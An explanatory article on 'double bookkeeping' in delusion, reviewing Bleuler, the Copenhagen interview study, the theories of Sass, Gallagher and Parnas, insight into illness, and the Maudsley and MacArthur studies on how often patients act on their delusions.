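# Double bookkeeping in delusion: asserted beliefs that do not guide action

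## What is double bookkeeping in delusion?

Double bookkeeping is a psychiatric term for a pattern seen in some people with delusions, especially those with schizophrenia. The person lives in both a delusional reality and the ordinary shared one, and often does not act on the delusional one. Parnas, Urfer-Parnas and Stephensen (2020), in *Double bookkeeping and schizophrenia spectrum*, give an example from their clinical work. A man in hospital claims that the nurses are trying to poison him, then gladly eats the food they bring. Clinicians generally take such a claim as a sincere assertion, meaning that the speaker presents it as true and is not trying to deceive, joke or perform. Philosophers are interested in these cases because it is hard to say whether the person believes the claim.

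### What counts as a delusion

*Recent Work on the Nature and Development of Delusions* (Bortolotti and Miyazono, 2015) quotes the standard definition of delusion from the glossary of DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's 2013 diagnostic manual. A delusion is "a false belief based on incorrect inference about external reality" that the person holds firmly even though almost everyone else disagrees and despite "incontrovertible and obvious proof or evidence to the contrary". The definition excludes convictions that the person's own culture ordinarily accepts, such as articles of religious faith. It includes a value judgement only if the judgement is too extreme to be credible.

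Nearly every clause of this definition has drawn objections, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Delusion* (2009) includes several of them. A delusion can turn out to be true: the spouse of a man with delusional jealousy may really be having an affair. Some delusions do not concern external reality, such as the conviction that one has no bodily organs. The chapter on schizophrenia in the same manual omits the word "false" and describes delusions as "fixed beliefs" that do not change in the light of conflicting evidence. Both passages assume that a delusion is a belief, which the case of the man eating his dinner puts in doubt. To leave that question open, we can define a delusion as a conviction, usually false and part of a mental disorder, that a person holds firmly against strong contrary evidence.

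Four types come up again and again in the literature on double bookkeeping:

- In a persecutory delusion, the person holds that others intend to harm them.
- In a grandiose delusion, the person claims some great talent, power, rank or mission.
- In the Capgras delusion, the person holds that an impostor has taken the place of a spouse or close relative.
- In the Cotard delusion, the person holds that they are dead or have no body.

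### Bleuler's two sets of books

Eugen Bleuler, the Swiss psychiatrist who founded the concept of schizophrenia, introduced the term "double-entry bookkeeping" in his 1911 monograph *Dementia Praecox or the Group of Schizophrenias*. His patients knew both the real state of affairs and the falsified one, and they answered from either, or from both together, as the circumstances suggested. To one patient, the physician was Dr. N. at one moment and a former lover at another. The metaphor is slightly off, because Bleuler had in mind something more like two sets of books, whereas double-entry bookkeeping records each transaction twice within one set, and the two entries have to balance. Parnas and colleagues find earlier observations of the same phenomenon in Philippe Pinel and Jean-Étienne Esquirol.

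His best-known examples concern rank. Patients who held that they were kings, emperors, popes or redeemers spent their days on "quite banal work", and none of the generals had ever tried to live up to his commission. Porcher, in *Delusion and Double Bookkeeping*, adds an example from Bleuler's later textbook, where patients who professed to be dogs failed to bark. (The 1911 book is less tidy on this point. It also mentions a woman who believed for a long time that she was a dog, and who often did bark.)

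Bleuler argued that confinement did not explain why patients failed to act on their delusions of rank, since those living at liberty did no more about their rank than those on the wards. He also recorded many exceptions. Patients with delusions of persecution attacked their supposed persecutors, took them to court or kept moving house, and one woman went to the theatre every night for two years hoping to speak to a "bridegroom" who did not know her. He still judged such acts rare relative to the number of delusions and the years they lasted, but later surveys of how often people act on delusions have called that impression into question.

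Bleuler introduced the phrase before his chapter on delusions, while discussing what he called the intact simple functions. He was arguing against the idea that schizophrenia consists in the loss of particular mental capacities such as memory, perception or orientation in time and place. He thought that a patient who gives the wrong year when asked, or no answer, may still know the right one. One woman who came to him from prison "did not know" that it was 1899, but immediately afterwards said that she had gone to prison in 1897 and stayed there two years, so the correct year was available to her all along. Other patients who had hardly spoken a coherent sentence for years turned out to have registered everything that happened around them, down to the day and the hour.

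If Bleuler was right, the man who eats in the poisoned-food case knows what a meal is and who is serving it. He has an accurate picture of the ward and uses it, but he also says that the nurses are poisoning him. Bleuler did not define double bookkeeping or explain what produces it.

Most of the evidence still comes from schizophrenia. Parnas and colleagues compare two people with nearly the same delusion. A 50-year-old woman with delusional disorder, a condition in which lasting delusions occur with little other disturbance, thought that her tap water was toxic. She complained to her doctor, prompted several technical inspections, wrote to one authority after another, and eventually suspected a conspiracy involving the doctor, the technical authorities and the mayor. A man with schizophrenia who also thought his water was toxic contacted nobody. He stored it in special containers in "fresh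 air" and then drank it. He went to some trouble over the water, but he did not try to establish the danger with other people or get someone to remove it.

Rossi Grauenfels, Henriksen and Nordgaard (2026), in *Delusional disorder and its differentiation from schizophrenia*, looked for the same contrast in 46 case histories of delusional disorder by the psychiatrists who first shaped the concept. They found double bookkeeping in one patient, who they think would probably receive a schizophrenia-spectrum diagnosis today. The count fits the clinical impression, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The early psychiatrists chose these cases to illustrate a disorder they already regarded as distinct from schizophrenia, so they were less likely to include patients with schizophrenia-like features. They may also have failed to record double bookkeeping because they were not looking for it.

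### Why the cases are puzzling

People ordinarily explain what someone does by what that person believes and wants. A woman takes an umbrella because she believes it will rain and wants to stay dry. Beliefs and wants also help predict behavior, so someone who wants to live and believes there is poison on the plate can be expected not to eat from it. In Bortolotti and Miyazono's example, believing that an untamed lion is in the room may make a person run away, whereas imagining one may not. Since a sincere assertion is normally good evidence of a belief, it also gives us reason to expect the person to act accordingly. The man in the hospital did not, even though it would have been easy because he only had to avoid eating.

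Some part of the explanation must be wrong. Perhaps he does not really believe what he says. Perhaps he believes it, but hunger or indifference to his own survival outweighs it. He might also believe that the nurses are *trying* to poison him without believing that they have poisoned this particular meal. The published vignette is only a couple of sentences long and does not rule out any of these possibilities. Bortolotti and Miyazono use the same example, or a very similar one, as do Rossi Grauenfels and colleagues, which is heavy reliance on such a short report.

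How firm the expectation is also depends on what the delusion is about. A man who thinks an impostor has replaced his wife ought to be looking for her. It is much less clear what behavior would be consistent with the Cotard delusion, because nobody has a settled idea of how a dead person should behave. Some patients have taken the delusion to mean that they should stop eating and washing, and have done so.

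Beliefs do more than guide action. According to functionalism, a position in the philosophy of mind that the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science dates to the mid-20th century, a mental state is the kind of state it is because of its causal role, meaning what causes it and what it causes. In line with this view, Miyazono and Bortolotti (2014) write of "belief-roles" in *The Causal Role Argument against Doxasticism about Delusions*. The belief-role is the set of causes and effects typical of belief, and it has four parts.

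Beliefs respond to evidence. A man who suspected for ordinary reasons that his food was poisoned would start to doubt it after some weeks of eating with no ill effects.

Beliefs also fit with the person's other beliefs. Someone who thought that nurses were poisoning patients would conclude that the nurses were criminals and that the man in the next bed was in danger. Delusions can fit very badly with what else the person believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a woman who told an interviewer that her husband had died four years earlier and been cremated, and said in the same interview that he was a patient in the hospital where she was staying.

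Then there is action guidance, the part that a belief plays, together with what a person wants, in determining what the person does.

Finally, beliefs prompt suitable feelings. A man who thinks his food may kill him ought to be frightened at mealtimes. But Bleuler's patients sometimes described the most horrible persecutions with complete indifference, or with a smile.

A delusion may fit some parts of this role and not others. A woman who is terrified of her persecutors but stays where they can find her has the expected feelings but does not act on them. The man with the poisoned food seems to lack both the feelings and the behavior, since he eats gladly. Resistance to evidence is less useful for identifying double bookkeeping, because it is part of the definition of delusion and so also occurs in delusions that people act on.

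### Inaction, contrary action and double reality

Writers on delusion use the term "double bookkeeping" in different ways. Bortolotti and Miyazono use it for conflicting commitments within one person, which usually appear as a mismatch between what the person says and does. Parnas and colleagues use it to mean that the patient lives on two levels of reality at once, one shared with everybody else and one private, and they treat a failure to act as only one sign of this. They distinguish it from ordinary inconsistency. Someone who argues for both the equal distribution of wealth and unrestricted capitalism, for example, is confused about a single world. It helps to separate three things the term covers, because the evidence for each is different.

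Inaction is doing nothing about a delusion. Examples include Bleuler's emperors, who did menial jobs, and the husband with a Capgras delusion who believes his wife has been replaced but doesn't worry about her or look for her. Inaction is the least surprising of the three because it can have so many ordinary causes. Porcher points out that cognitive states cause action only together with motivational ones, and motivation is often impaired in disorders that involve delusions. Many people with schizophrenia have avolition, a reduced ability to start and sustain goal-directed action. Others are depressed, or afraid that they will be committed to hospital if they act on their delusions.

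In contrary action, a person behaves as though the delusion were false. Parnas and colleagues describe a patient on an open ward who claimed that CIA agents had surrounded the hospital and were waiting to kill him. He went out to a kiosk and bought an ice cream, apparently undisturbed. Some people with the Capgras delusion are cooperative, even flirtatious, with the supposed impostor. Bleuler tells of a woman who, on leaving the institution, said a heartfelt goodbye to the tormentor she believed had often wanted to kill her. He also describes patients who confidently gave their doctors letters to post that accused those same doctors of stealing their mail. Low motivation explains cases like these rather poorly, since the man at the kiosk, for example, was motivated enough to go out.

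Double reality is an experience, and clinicians learn about it mainly from what patients tell them. Elyn Saks, a professor who has written about her own illness, compares her life to two trains on parallel tracks. People who experience a double reality may still act on their delusions. Parnas and colleagues observe that in acute psychosis patients tend to merge the two worlds and may then act out the delusional one, which is why double bookkeeping is easiest to see in people who are stable or in the early stages of illness. Porcher quotes a patient who had always half doubted their strange ideas about microwaves and a brand of baked goods, but for long periods acted as if those ideas were beyond question. Inaction is also not enough to show that someone experiences a double reality, since a deeply depressed man who does nothing about his persecutors may experience only one reality, in which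 he sees no hope.

Doxasticism is the view that delusions are beliefs, and anti-doxasticism is the view that they are not beliefs, or not fully beliefs. One of the main arguments for anti-doxasticism is that people can fail to act on their delusions.

Researchers can also compare statements with conduct in a language model agent. A language model is a computer program that produces text using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. A language model agent is a language model that takes actions in an environment over several steps, such as making moves in a game or using software tools. A researcher can ask the model about a fact, then check whether its next action makes sense given its answer and the goal of the task. The researcher has a record of both the answer and the action, and can run the same situation many times, which isn't possible with a person.

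## How do patients experience the two realities?

Stephensen, Urfer-Parnas and Parnas (2023) interviewed 25 patients in Copenhagen at length about double reality. Their paper, *Double bookkeeping in schizophrenia spectrum disorder*, is based on the fullest set of interviews on the subject, and they knew of no earlier empirical study of it.

### The Copenhagen interviews

The patients came from three psychiatric centers in the Danish capital region, where their care staff told them about the study. Of 33 people approached, 8 declined, mostly because they lacked the energy or could not fit in the extra trip. Seventeen of the participants were women, and the median age was 26. All but one met the diagnostic criteria for schizophrenia, and the other had schizotypal disorder, a related condition without full psychosis. Eight were in hospital and the rest were outpatients. Nobody in acute psychosis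 took part, since patients had to be able to sit through a long conversation.

Helene Stephensen, a philosopher who had worked for four years in a psychiatric hospital, conducted the interviews, and the psychiatrist Annick Urfer-Parnas joined her for most of them. Each took one to four hours, sometimes over several sessions. After taking a life history, Stephensen followed the patient's own story as long as it covered four topics: the experience of two realities, how it had begun and developed, what sort of truth the psychotic or private reality had, and whether the patient thought of it as an illness. Stephensen explains in her doctoral thesis, *Madness and its Double* (2023), that a bare "yes" did not count and the patient had to describe the experience.

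The researchers recorded and transcribed the interviews, then used thematic analysis. Each of the three authors read the transcripts repeatedly and picked out themes, which they discussed until they agreed. A fifth topic, the difficulty of putting psychotic experience into words, emerged from the transcripts.

Twenty-four of the 25 patients described living in two realities. The interviewers could not get enough information from the remaining patient to tell. Eighteen took the second reality to be another dimension, truer than the ordinary one. One woman said she could "tap into" an understanding of how everything in the world was connected, and thought supernatural beings there were deciding what happened. The other six described a private inner world and did not think it gave them access to anything beyond themselves. One of them compared it to a film that kept running during dinner with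 the family.

The method probably contributed to the high figure of 24 out of 25. The information sheet told patients that the study concerned a feeling of being divided between a private and a shared world, although it added that they did not need to recognize the feeling to take part. The interview guide begins with the explicit feeling of living in two worlds and suggests asking patients whether they have ever had it. The interviewers also already held the theory, which the three authors published in 2020 while the interviews were still going on. The same three people then interpreted the transcripts.

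The sample leaves out many people with schizophrenia, because the volunteers were well and articulate enough to talk for hours about the nature of reality. The study also had no comparison group. Stephensen and colleagues conclude that double bookkeeping is specific to schizophrenia and closely related conditions, but interviews with patients from that group alone cannot establish this. It would help to put the same questions to people with delusional disorder, whom Rossi Grauenfels and colleagues describe as having a "single-world orientation" because they keep searching the shared world for confirmation of their delusions. It would also help to ask people without psychiatric illness who daydream a great deal, since at least one of the six patients with an inner world called it a daydream.

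Leading questions can get people to agree that they live in two worlds, but they do not easily explain the odd, specific details these patients went on to give. The interviews are therefore better evidence of what double reality is like than of how common it is.

### Certainty, remission and collision

Most of the patients could tell their psychotic experiences from everyday ones and knew that other people did not share them, but this did not make them doubtful. One patient had once thought they were Jesus, or chosen for some great task. When asked how they knew, the patient said it was a truth like "gravity exists". Stephensen and colleagues compare this certainty to that of someone with a toothache, who does not wonder whether the pain is real and has no use for evidence about it. The comparison helps explain how a conviction could last without outside support. It works less well for the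 claim to be Jesus because that claim, unlike a pain, is true or false of the world other people live in.

The realities were also less clearly separated than the general finding suggests. One patient, who believed in several dimensions lying very close together, sometimes wondered which one they had just entered, because the dimensions looked alike: "It's not like the sky is suddenly pink."

Most patients reported that the sense of two realities persisted in remission, with one or the other more prominent at different times, and that their psychotic experiences remained significant to them. One woman had believed that her frontal lobes were made of starlight. She could now see that this made no sense, but deep inside she still felt that it was true.

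Parnas and colleagues describe a similar case, a woman in remission who said in a teaching interview that she no longer had any strange ideas. Her illness had begun with a feeling that someone had bugged her telephone. When the supervisor asked her why it had been bugged, she answered, "This question I ask myself too to this very day." Parnas and colleagues conclude that her original conviction was entirely intact. They may be right, but the supervisor had asked as if the bugging were real, and the woman may simply have gone along with that.

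Patients felt most at ease when they could keep the two realities apart, and in those periods they usually did not act on their psychotic experiences. Before a hospital stay, the psychotic reality typically became more invasive, until the two realities collided and the patient confused them. Even then, many patients knew perfectly well what was going on around them but struggled to communicate it.

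Elyn Saks, a professor, compares her life to two trains in her memoir *The Center Cannot Hold* (2007). One carried her academic work, her books and her family, while the other carried the confusing and frightening workings of her mind. "The struggle was to keep the trains parallel on their tracks," she writes, and to prevent a violent collision.

Stephensen and colleagues hold that the two realities can exist side by side without conflict because they are incommensurable, meaning that no common standard applies to both. If so, it is unclear why keeping them apart should take any effort, yet one of their own interviewees complained of the time and energy it took to live on two tracks. A patient of Parnas and colleagues used to hear her mother talking about her when her mother was somewhere else. In the evening her mother would deny having said anything, and the patient did not know whether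 to believe the voice or her mother, so for her the two did conflict. Incommensurability may be a fair description of the calmer periods, but it does not fit cases like this one.

### Schreber and Sass's two books

Daniel Paul Schreber, an appeal judge in Saxony who spent thirteen years in asylums, wrote a famous first-person account of a delusional reality, *Memoirs of My Nervous Illness* (1903). He was convinced that divine forces were turning him into a woman so that he could give birth to a new race and redeem the world. The superintendent of his asylum wrote in a legal brief that Schreber regarded his delusions as unassailable truth and as an adequate motive for action. Schreber agreed that he believed them but denied that they motivated his actions. As Porcher quotes him, his delusional system was "unshakeable certainty", but it concerned only God and the beyond, and so could "never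 in any way influence my behavior in any worldly matter".

This is a very clear statement of double bookkeeping, but Schreber had a strong reason to make it, since the legal case concerned whether he was fit to manage his own affairs. Despite his denial, the delusion evidently had some influence on how he spent his time. He records standing in front of a mirror, stripped to the waist and wearing jewelry, and having the impression of a female bosom, though he might not have counted this as a worldly matter.

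The psychologist Louis Sass, who revived interest in double bookkeeping in the 1990s, drew heavily on Schreber. As Porcher explains Sass's account, the patient keeps two books with different standards of confirmation. The first is an everyday book, which people without delusions also keep. The patient tests the thoughts in this book by standards that other people share, and these thoughts guide reasoning and action and bring the feelings that go with them. Even a severely deluded person keeps most beliefs in this book. The second is a private book, where the shared standards no longer apply and thoughts lose their usual links to reasoning, action and feeling.

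The philosopher Philip Gerrans illustrates the difference with a violent headache that prompts the thought "I have a brain tumor". Someone who enters this thought in the everyday book soon crosses it out, because he remembers being hit on the head at boxing practice. If he enters it in the private book instead, it stays there because he has no commitment to replacing it with a better explanation.

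This explains both the patient's certainty and his inaction. If he never checks a delusion, evidence cannot dislodge it, and if the delusion has no link to action, he will not act on it. It is still unclear why a thought ends up in one reality or the other, and which reality guides the patient when he is served a meal. Subject matter cannot explain the division, because although Schreber's delusions may have been about the beyond, other delusions are about things in the ordinary world, such as poisoned food and CIA agents.

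The man who believes his tap water is toxic is also hard to classify. His use of special containers suggests that the delusion belongs in the everyday book, but his lack of interest in having the water tested suggests that it belongs in the private one. If we assign a delusion to the everyday book whenever the patient acts on it and to the private book whenever he doesn't, the two books redescribe his behavior without explaining it.

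In the lecture abstract *Delusions and Double Book-keeping*, Sass writes that there seems to be a range of ways in which things can depart from normal reality, which blend into one another, rather than a single delusional alternative to the ordinary world. This is probably closer to what patients report than a division into two realities, but it makes a patient's state at a given moment even harder to explain, because there are more states to account for.

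Sass has argued that both the psychotic and the shared reality seem unreal to the patient, and that this allows them to coexist. Stephensen objects that most of her interviewees found the psychotic reality more real than the shared one.

### Gallagher's multiple realities

Gallagher (2009), in *Delusional realities*, proposes that a person with a delusion has entered an alternative reality. He takes the idea from the psychologist William James, who wrote of "sub-universes", and from Alfred Schutz, who developed it. People spend most of their time in everyday reality, where they work, eat and meet each other. They leave it for a while when they dream, read a novel, watch a play or become absorbed in a video game. A woman watching a play does more than suppose that certain things are happening, since she gets excited or upset about them. When the lights come on, she goes home. Gallagher compares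 some delusions to a theatre where the lights do not come on. He adds that delusions are often as idiosyncratic as dreams, unlike plays and games, which are made for other people to share.

On this hypothesis, a delusion belongs to its own reality, as a murder on stage belongs to the play, and it is a mistake to treat it as a belief about the everyday world. A man with the Capgras delusion can therefore regard his wife as an impostor in the delusional reality and happily eat the food she gives him in the everyday one. Gallagher also expects patients who shift back to everyday reality to be able to see how strange the delusion is, and some can. One man maintained that duplicates had replaced his house and family. When his interviewer asked what he would think if somebody else told him this, he said he would find it extremely hard to believe, and he said of telling it himself, "I feel that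 I'm concocting a story."

This leaves open why the husband would be in the everyday reality at mealtimes. Gallagher adopts the philosopher Naomi Eilan's suggestion that a strong and idiosyncratic emotional attunement keeps the patient in the delusional reality. *Gallagher on Delusional Realities* (2012), a critical philosophy blog post about his chapter, points out that he does not explore what this attunement is. Gallagher acknowledges that he is offering only a framework for a causal explanation, and he recommends research into how often patients shift between realities and what the transitions are like.

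In *Multiple Realities and Hybrid Objects*, Cermolacce and colleagues (2018) ask what allows a patient to switch between realities, and whether both are always accessible. They propose that "hybrid objects" belong to several realities at once and can help to free a patient from any one of them. A later chapter, *Delusional Realities, World-Traveling and Transitional Objects* (2023), develops the idea that certain objects let a person pass from one reality to another, and suggests that psychotherapists might use them. This is an incomplete answer to the question about mealtimes. A plate of hospital food belongs to both realities, as poison in the delusional one and dinner in the everyday one, but that does not explain why the patient is in one rather than the other at a given meal.

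Switching may be the wrong picture, because it suggests that the patient is in one reality at a time. The Copenhagen patients often described both at once, like the one whose film kept running through dinner. Stephensen also recounts a case of Bleuler's in which a patient mistook his doctor for a hated shoemaker and berated him. As soon as the patient stopped, he knew exactly what the doctor had been doing in the meantime. She objects that the comparison with theatre and games overlooks how deeply schizophrenia alters a person's whole sense of reality. Gallagher does recognize an important difference, which is that people at the theatre still know they are watching a play, whereas patients lose that knowledge. But the comparison does not explain this loss, which is what most needs explaining.

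### A disturbance of selfhood

Parnas and colleagues argue that double bookkeeping extends well beyond delusions, which are Sass and Gallagher's main concern. In their experience, people with schizophrenia rarely confuse the voices they hear with real sounds. One patient knew that no man was standing there talking and that it was all happening in the patient's own head, but still regarded it as "my reality". Many patients think of their voices as thoughts until a clinician calls them voices.

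Parnas and colleagues also find signs of double bookkeeping long before psychosis begins. Patients often recall feeling different from others as children, before they could say what the difference was. One man said that as a boy he had doubted whether his parents were his biological parents and had sometimes felt that he was not human. Most of the patients in the later interview study traced their two realities back to childhood or early adolescence. These are adults' memories, and years of illness may have influenced them.

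Parnas and colleagues explain this in terms of a very basic form of selfhood. People ordinarily experience their thoughts as their own, without having to work out whose they are. Following the French philosopher Michel Henry, Parnas and colleagues attribute this to "auto-affection", a feeling of one's own experience from within that does not depend on what the experience is about. This feeling is also immune to a certain kind of error, and they quote Descartes, who observed that someone asleep may be wrong to think he is seeing a light but cannot be wrong that he *seems* to see one.

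They propose that auto-affection becomes unstable in schizophrenia. Some of the person's own thoughts and feelings begin to seem alien, although they still arise in the most intimate part of life and have the certainty of something felt from within. The person experiences this as a breakthrough into another reality, which takes on definite content, such as persecution or a special mission, only later. One of their patients, a 22-year-old man, was overwhelmed by happiness while meeting old friends in an amusement park. On the way home, it suddenly occurred to him that he might be a savior. A patient in the interview study described a paranoid fear that was already there on the inside, "and then it found its target".

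If the certainty comes before the claim, it is easier to understand why evidence against the claim has so little effect, and why patients with schizophrenia often don't look for evidence in its favor. The account explains patients' actions less well. A person could be certain of a feeling without acting on it, but once a patient says that the nurses are poisoning him, he is making a claim about the nurses, and patients in acute psychosis sometimes act on such claims. An unstable sense of self, which on this view lasts for years, cannot by itself explain why someone ignores a delusion one week and acts on it the next.

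Parnas and colleagues also distinguish the divided self in schizophrenia from multiple personality, now called dissociative identity disorder, with which it can be confused. In multiple personality, as they understand it, distinct personalities take turns, often without being aware of each other, whereas in schizophrenia one person is aware of both realities together. They cite Ida, a patient of the Swiss psychiatrist Jakob Wyrsch. To an observer she seemed to be two people, one living in the everyday world and the other in a delusional world, but for her both worlds were part of the same experience. Bleuler's patient who berated the shoemaker also fits this description, since he had been following what the doctor was doing all along.

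Parnas and colleagues also quote the autobiography of a man with schizophrenia, who writes that a small upset, such as watching a *Star Wars* film, could divide his thinking. One part seemed dark and external to him, while the part he identified with felt trapped in a corner of his mind, and the two would "brush each other and collide". His account supports the distinction between double bookkeeping and multiple personality. It also gives an example of what can disturb the balance between the two realities, which the theories barely cover.

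### Insight into illness

Clinicians say that a patient lacks insight when the patient does not recognize being ill. By that standard the Copenhagen patients had poor insight, since none of them regarded their condition as an illness comparable to a physical one. They were more willing to call their anxiety, depression and lack of energy an illness. All but one saw something positive in their condition, most often creativity, and several were afraid that medication would take it away. One man's thinking revolved around the idea that he was Jesus. He told the interviewer that he now knew this was a delusion and part of his illness, which by itself would have suggested good insight, but he added that he could not help it if other people still thought he was Jesus.

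Parnas and colleagues think that apparent poor insight in schizophrenia is often double bookkeeping. The patient can accept the doctor's account as true in the shared reality, and even take the medication, while remaining convinced of something else. They interpret Saks this way. She recognized that her words and actions would lead others to diagnose schizophrenia, but thought that people who knew enough would see that she did not really have it. They infer that she felt she had access to a deeper layer of reality. She may have had a much more ordinary belief, that her doctors were mistaken.

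Nilsson, Nordgaard and colleagues (2025), in *Poor insight and self-disorders in schizophrenia*, tested a prediction of the selfhood account, that poor insight should accompany disturbances of selfhood. They assessed 67 patients, 59 of them with schizophrenia and none in an acute phase. They measured disturbances of selfhood, such as thoughts that feel anonymous or estranged, with an interview checklist of 57 main items, and insight with a single item from a standard symptom scale. The 46 patients with impaired insight averaged 22.4 on the selfhood checklist, and the 21 with good insight averaged 16.9. The groups did not differ significantly in the severity of psychotic, depressive or negative symptoms (such as avolition), so the patients with impaired insight do not seem to have simply been more ill.

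However, the relationship is modest, with disturbances of selfhood accounting for about 8 percent of the variation in insight. The two measures may also overlap, because Nilsson and colleagues count reported access to a hidden dimension of reality as a disturbance of selfhood, and patients who report such access are unlikely to call it an illness.

Surprisingly, the patients with impaired insight scored higher on intelligence tests, averaging 102.6 against 96.0. Most earlier studies had found a weak relationship in the opposite direction. Nilsson and colleagues speculate that less intelligent patients may have more difficulty putting a double orientation into words. The study did not measure double bookkeeping itself, so the evidence connecting it with poor insight still comes from interviews and case reports.

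## How often do people act on their delusions?

Bleuler's view that patients rarely act on their delusions went largely unchallenged for about eighty years, and psychiatric textbooks still repeated it in the 1980s. Wessely, Buchanan and colleagues (1993), in *Acting on delusions. I*, looked for data to support it and found hardly any. The existing studies were of offenders, who are not typical of people with delusions, so the team set out to count how often patients on ordinary London psychiatric wards had acted on their delusions.

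### The Maudsley study

For seven months the researchers checked each day's acute admissions to the Bethlem Royal and Maudsley Hospitals, later adding Dulwich Hospital. They found 98 adults with a psychotic illness and at least one delusion that did not simply match their mood, as a delusion of guilt may in severe depression. Fifteen refused or were too disordered in their thinking to be interviewed. The remaining 83 had been ill for more than seven years on average.

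An interviewer went through each patient's delusions and asked which one mattered most. The rest of the interview followed the Maudsley Assessment of Delusions Schedule, a set of questions about this principal belief and what it had led the patient to do in the past month. Patients counted as acting on the delusion if it had led them to do something, such as writing to somebody, running away or hitting someone, or to give something up, such as going to work.

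Thirty-five percent of the patients said they had tried to stop whatever they thought was happening, and a quarter had tried to protect themselves. Slightly more than a third had stopped meeting friends. Fifteen patients (19 percent) said they had avoided eating or drinking something because of the delusion, as one would expect of the man who says the nurses are poisoning him.

The researchers also interviewed 59 informants, mostly close relatives, without knowing what the patients had said. They asked about unusual behavior in the month before admission, such as locking doors, refusing food or contacting the police, but not about the patient's state of mind. Four clinicians then independently rated this behavior as unrelated, probably related or definitely related to the patient's delusions, and the majority rating was used. Unlike the informant interviews, these ratings were not blind,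 because the clinicians had to know the delusions and one of them had also interviewed patients.

The clinicians judged whether the behavior fitted the delusion, because Wessely and colleagues considered it impossible to know whether the delusion had caused it. Even the fit can be hard to recognize. One man wore a green tie because he believed the IRA was watching him and the tie would protect him, but an observer who didn't know this would have seen nothing unusual. Another patient's main delusion was that thoughts entered his mind "from spaces in the air". It was unclear what behavior would follow from this belief, so the clinicians recorded him as not acting on it, although he had behaved unusually.

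### One study, several figures

The study does not yield a single rate, because the answer depends on who described the behavior and what counted.

| Who described the behavior | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | At least one action because of the main delusion | 60% |
| Patient | Three or more actions | 20% |
| Informant | Behavior that probably or definitely fitted the main delusion | 28 of 59 (47%) |
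| Informant | Behavior that definitely fitted the main delusion | 17 of 59 (29%) |
| Informant | Behavior that probably or definitely fitted any delusion | 45 of 59 (76%) |
| Informant | Behavior that definitely fitted any delusion | 26 of 59 (44%) |

Wessely and colleagues put the share of patients who reported acting on their delusions at 60 percent in their results but at half in their abstract, and they do not explain the difference. Their highest figure, which they round to 77 percent, is easy to misread when quoted alone. It means that in about three-quarters of cases an informant described something the patient had done in the past month that at least probably fitted one of the patient's delusions. It does not show how many patients acted on their main delusion, or whether anyone did so regularly.

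Fewer patients count as having acted on their delusions under a stricter definition. Buchanan, Reed and colleagues (1993), in *Acting on delusions. II*, used the same interviews to compare patients who acted on their delusions with patients who did not. They did not count giving things up as acting, and they grouped patients who had done very little with those who had done nothing, which together made up 56 of the 79 patients analyzed. So although most patients reported acting in some way, most did very little beyond giving things up.

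The patients' and informants' accounts were statistically unrelated. A 22-year-old woman believed that people were using occult powers to harm her and denied having done anything about it. Her parents reported that she had assaulted them and her sister, climbed out of a window to escape, and gone to the police to complain of their diabolic powers. A 30-year-old woman believed that impostors had replaced people in her neighborhood. She said she had asked them who they really were and had visited other areas to look for somewhere to live. Her sister had noticed none of this and reported only that the woman bought food in certain shops and ate food for diabetics, though she was not diabetic.

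Wessely and colleagues think the two methods measure different things. Patients can report reasons that nobody else could guess, but their illness affects how they see their own conduct. Informants see only some of the conduct and none of the reasons. This is plausible, but it means that a patient may well count as acting on a delusion by one method and not by the other. The rates are therefore good evidence that patients commonly act on their delusions, but they don't reliably identify which patients do.

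Later studies using the same interview schedule have found similar rates. Patel (2019), in *Acting on delusions in patients suffering from schizophrenia*, reports that 51 of 77 patients in India (66 percent) had acted on their delusions. About a third had tried to protect themselves and 16 percent had moved or left home. The listed actions also include losing one's temper, which is a broad definition of acting. Verma (2023), in *Understanding and Managing Cognitive Distortions in Individuals With Schizophrenia*, found that 34 of 56 inpatients had acted, but this paper deserves less weight because it gives two different counts of the men in the sample and its discussion of anger contradicts the table of results.

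### Persecutory and grandiose delusions

People act on some kinds of delusion more than others. In the Maudsley study, clinicians linked behavior to a patient's main delusion significantly more often when that delusion was persecutory. Patients who had a grandiose delusion were less likely to act on *any* of their delusions. Wessely and colleagues warn against reading this as support for Bleuler's observations about kings and generals, because too few patients had a grandiose delusion as their main one to test whether people act on grandiose delusions in particular.

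A larger American study, *Dimensional Approach to Delusions* (Appelbaum et al., 1999), comes closer to testing it. It used data from the MacArthur Violence Risk Assessment Study, whose interviewers saw 1,136 recently admitted patients in Kansas City, Pittsburgh and Worcester, Massachusetts, and rated 328 of them as definitely or possibly delusional. Each of these 328 patients chose the delusion that had recently affected their life most, and the interviewer scored it for conviction, distress, action and several other features. Persecutory delusions scored significantly higher on both action and giving things up. Grandiose delusions scored significantly lower on action, even though patients held these and religious delusions with the greatest conviction.

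Bleuler therefore seems to have been right that people do relatively little about delusions of rank, but wrong to treat those delusions as typical. The difference makes some sense, because a man who thinks somebody is about to kill him has an urgent reason to act, whereas a man who thinks he is the emperor may expect other people to do things for him.

Some people do act on grandiose delusions. In the thesis *The phenomenological correlates of acting on delusions*, Buchanan (1996) retells the case of Thomas Lloyd, a patient at London's Bethlem Hospital in the early nineteenth century. Lloyd was so confident of his gifts for music and languages that he danced and sang in public and addressed foreign visitors "in miserable French". Buchanan points out that when someone with a grandiose delusion is also manic, it is hard to tell whether the delusion or the elevated mood caused the behavior.

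### Conviction, evidence and fear

Buchanan and colleagues found that patients who acted on their delusions were about as sure of them as patients who did not. Appelbaum and colleagues obtained the same result in a much larger sample, where conviction was unrelated both to action and to giving things up, although nearly all the other features they measured were related to each other. One reason may be that most people with a delusion are very sure of it, so conviction varies too little to show a relationship with anything else. Still, if certainty is such a poor guide to action in general, certainty without action seems less likely to be confined to a few striking cases.

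Fear was a better predictor of action. Nineteen of the 23 patients who acted said the delusion frightened them, compared with 26 of the 56 who did little or nothing. Sadness and anxiety were also associated with action. Anger was not, although Patel found that angry patients were more likely to act.

The patients who acted were also more interested in evidence. Thirteen of the 23 had looked for information that might confirm or refute their delusion, compared with 9 of 55 in the less active group. The interviewers raised a hypothetical objection with each patient. For example, they told a man who thought others were controlling him by radio waves that no mechanism could do this. Twelve of the 23 who acted became less sure of their delusion, while 45 of the 56 others ignored the objection or dismissed it as irrelevant.

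Buchanan and colleagues suggest that some patients act to test their delusions. The results also fit quite well with Sass's idea that patients keep delusions in a private book, since patients who do nothing about such a delusion should also take little interest in whether it is true.

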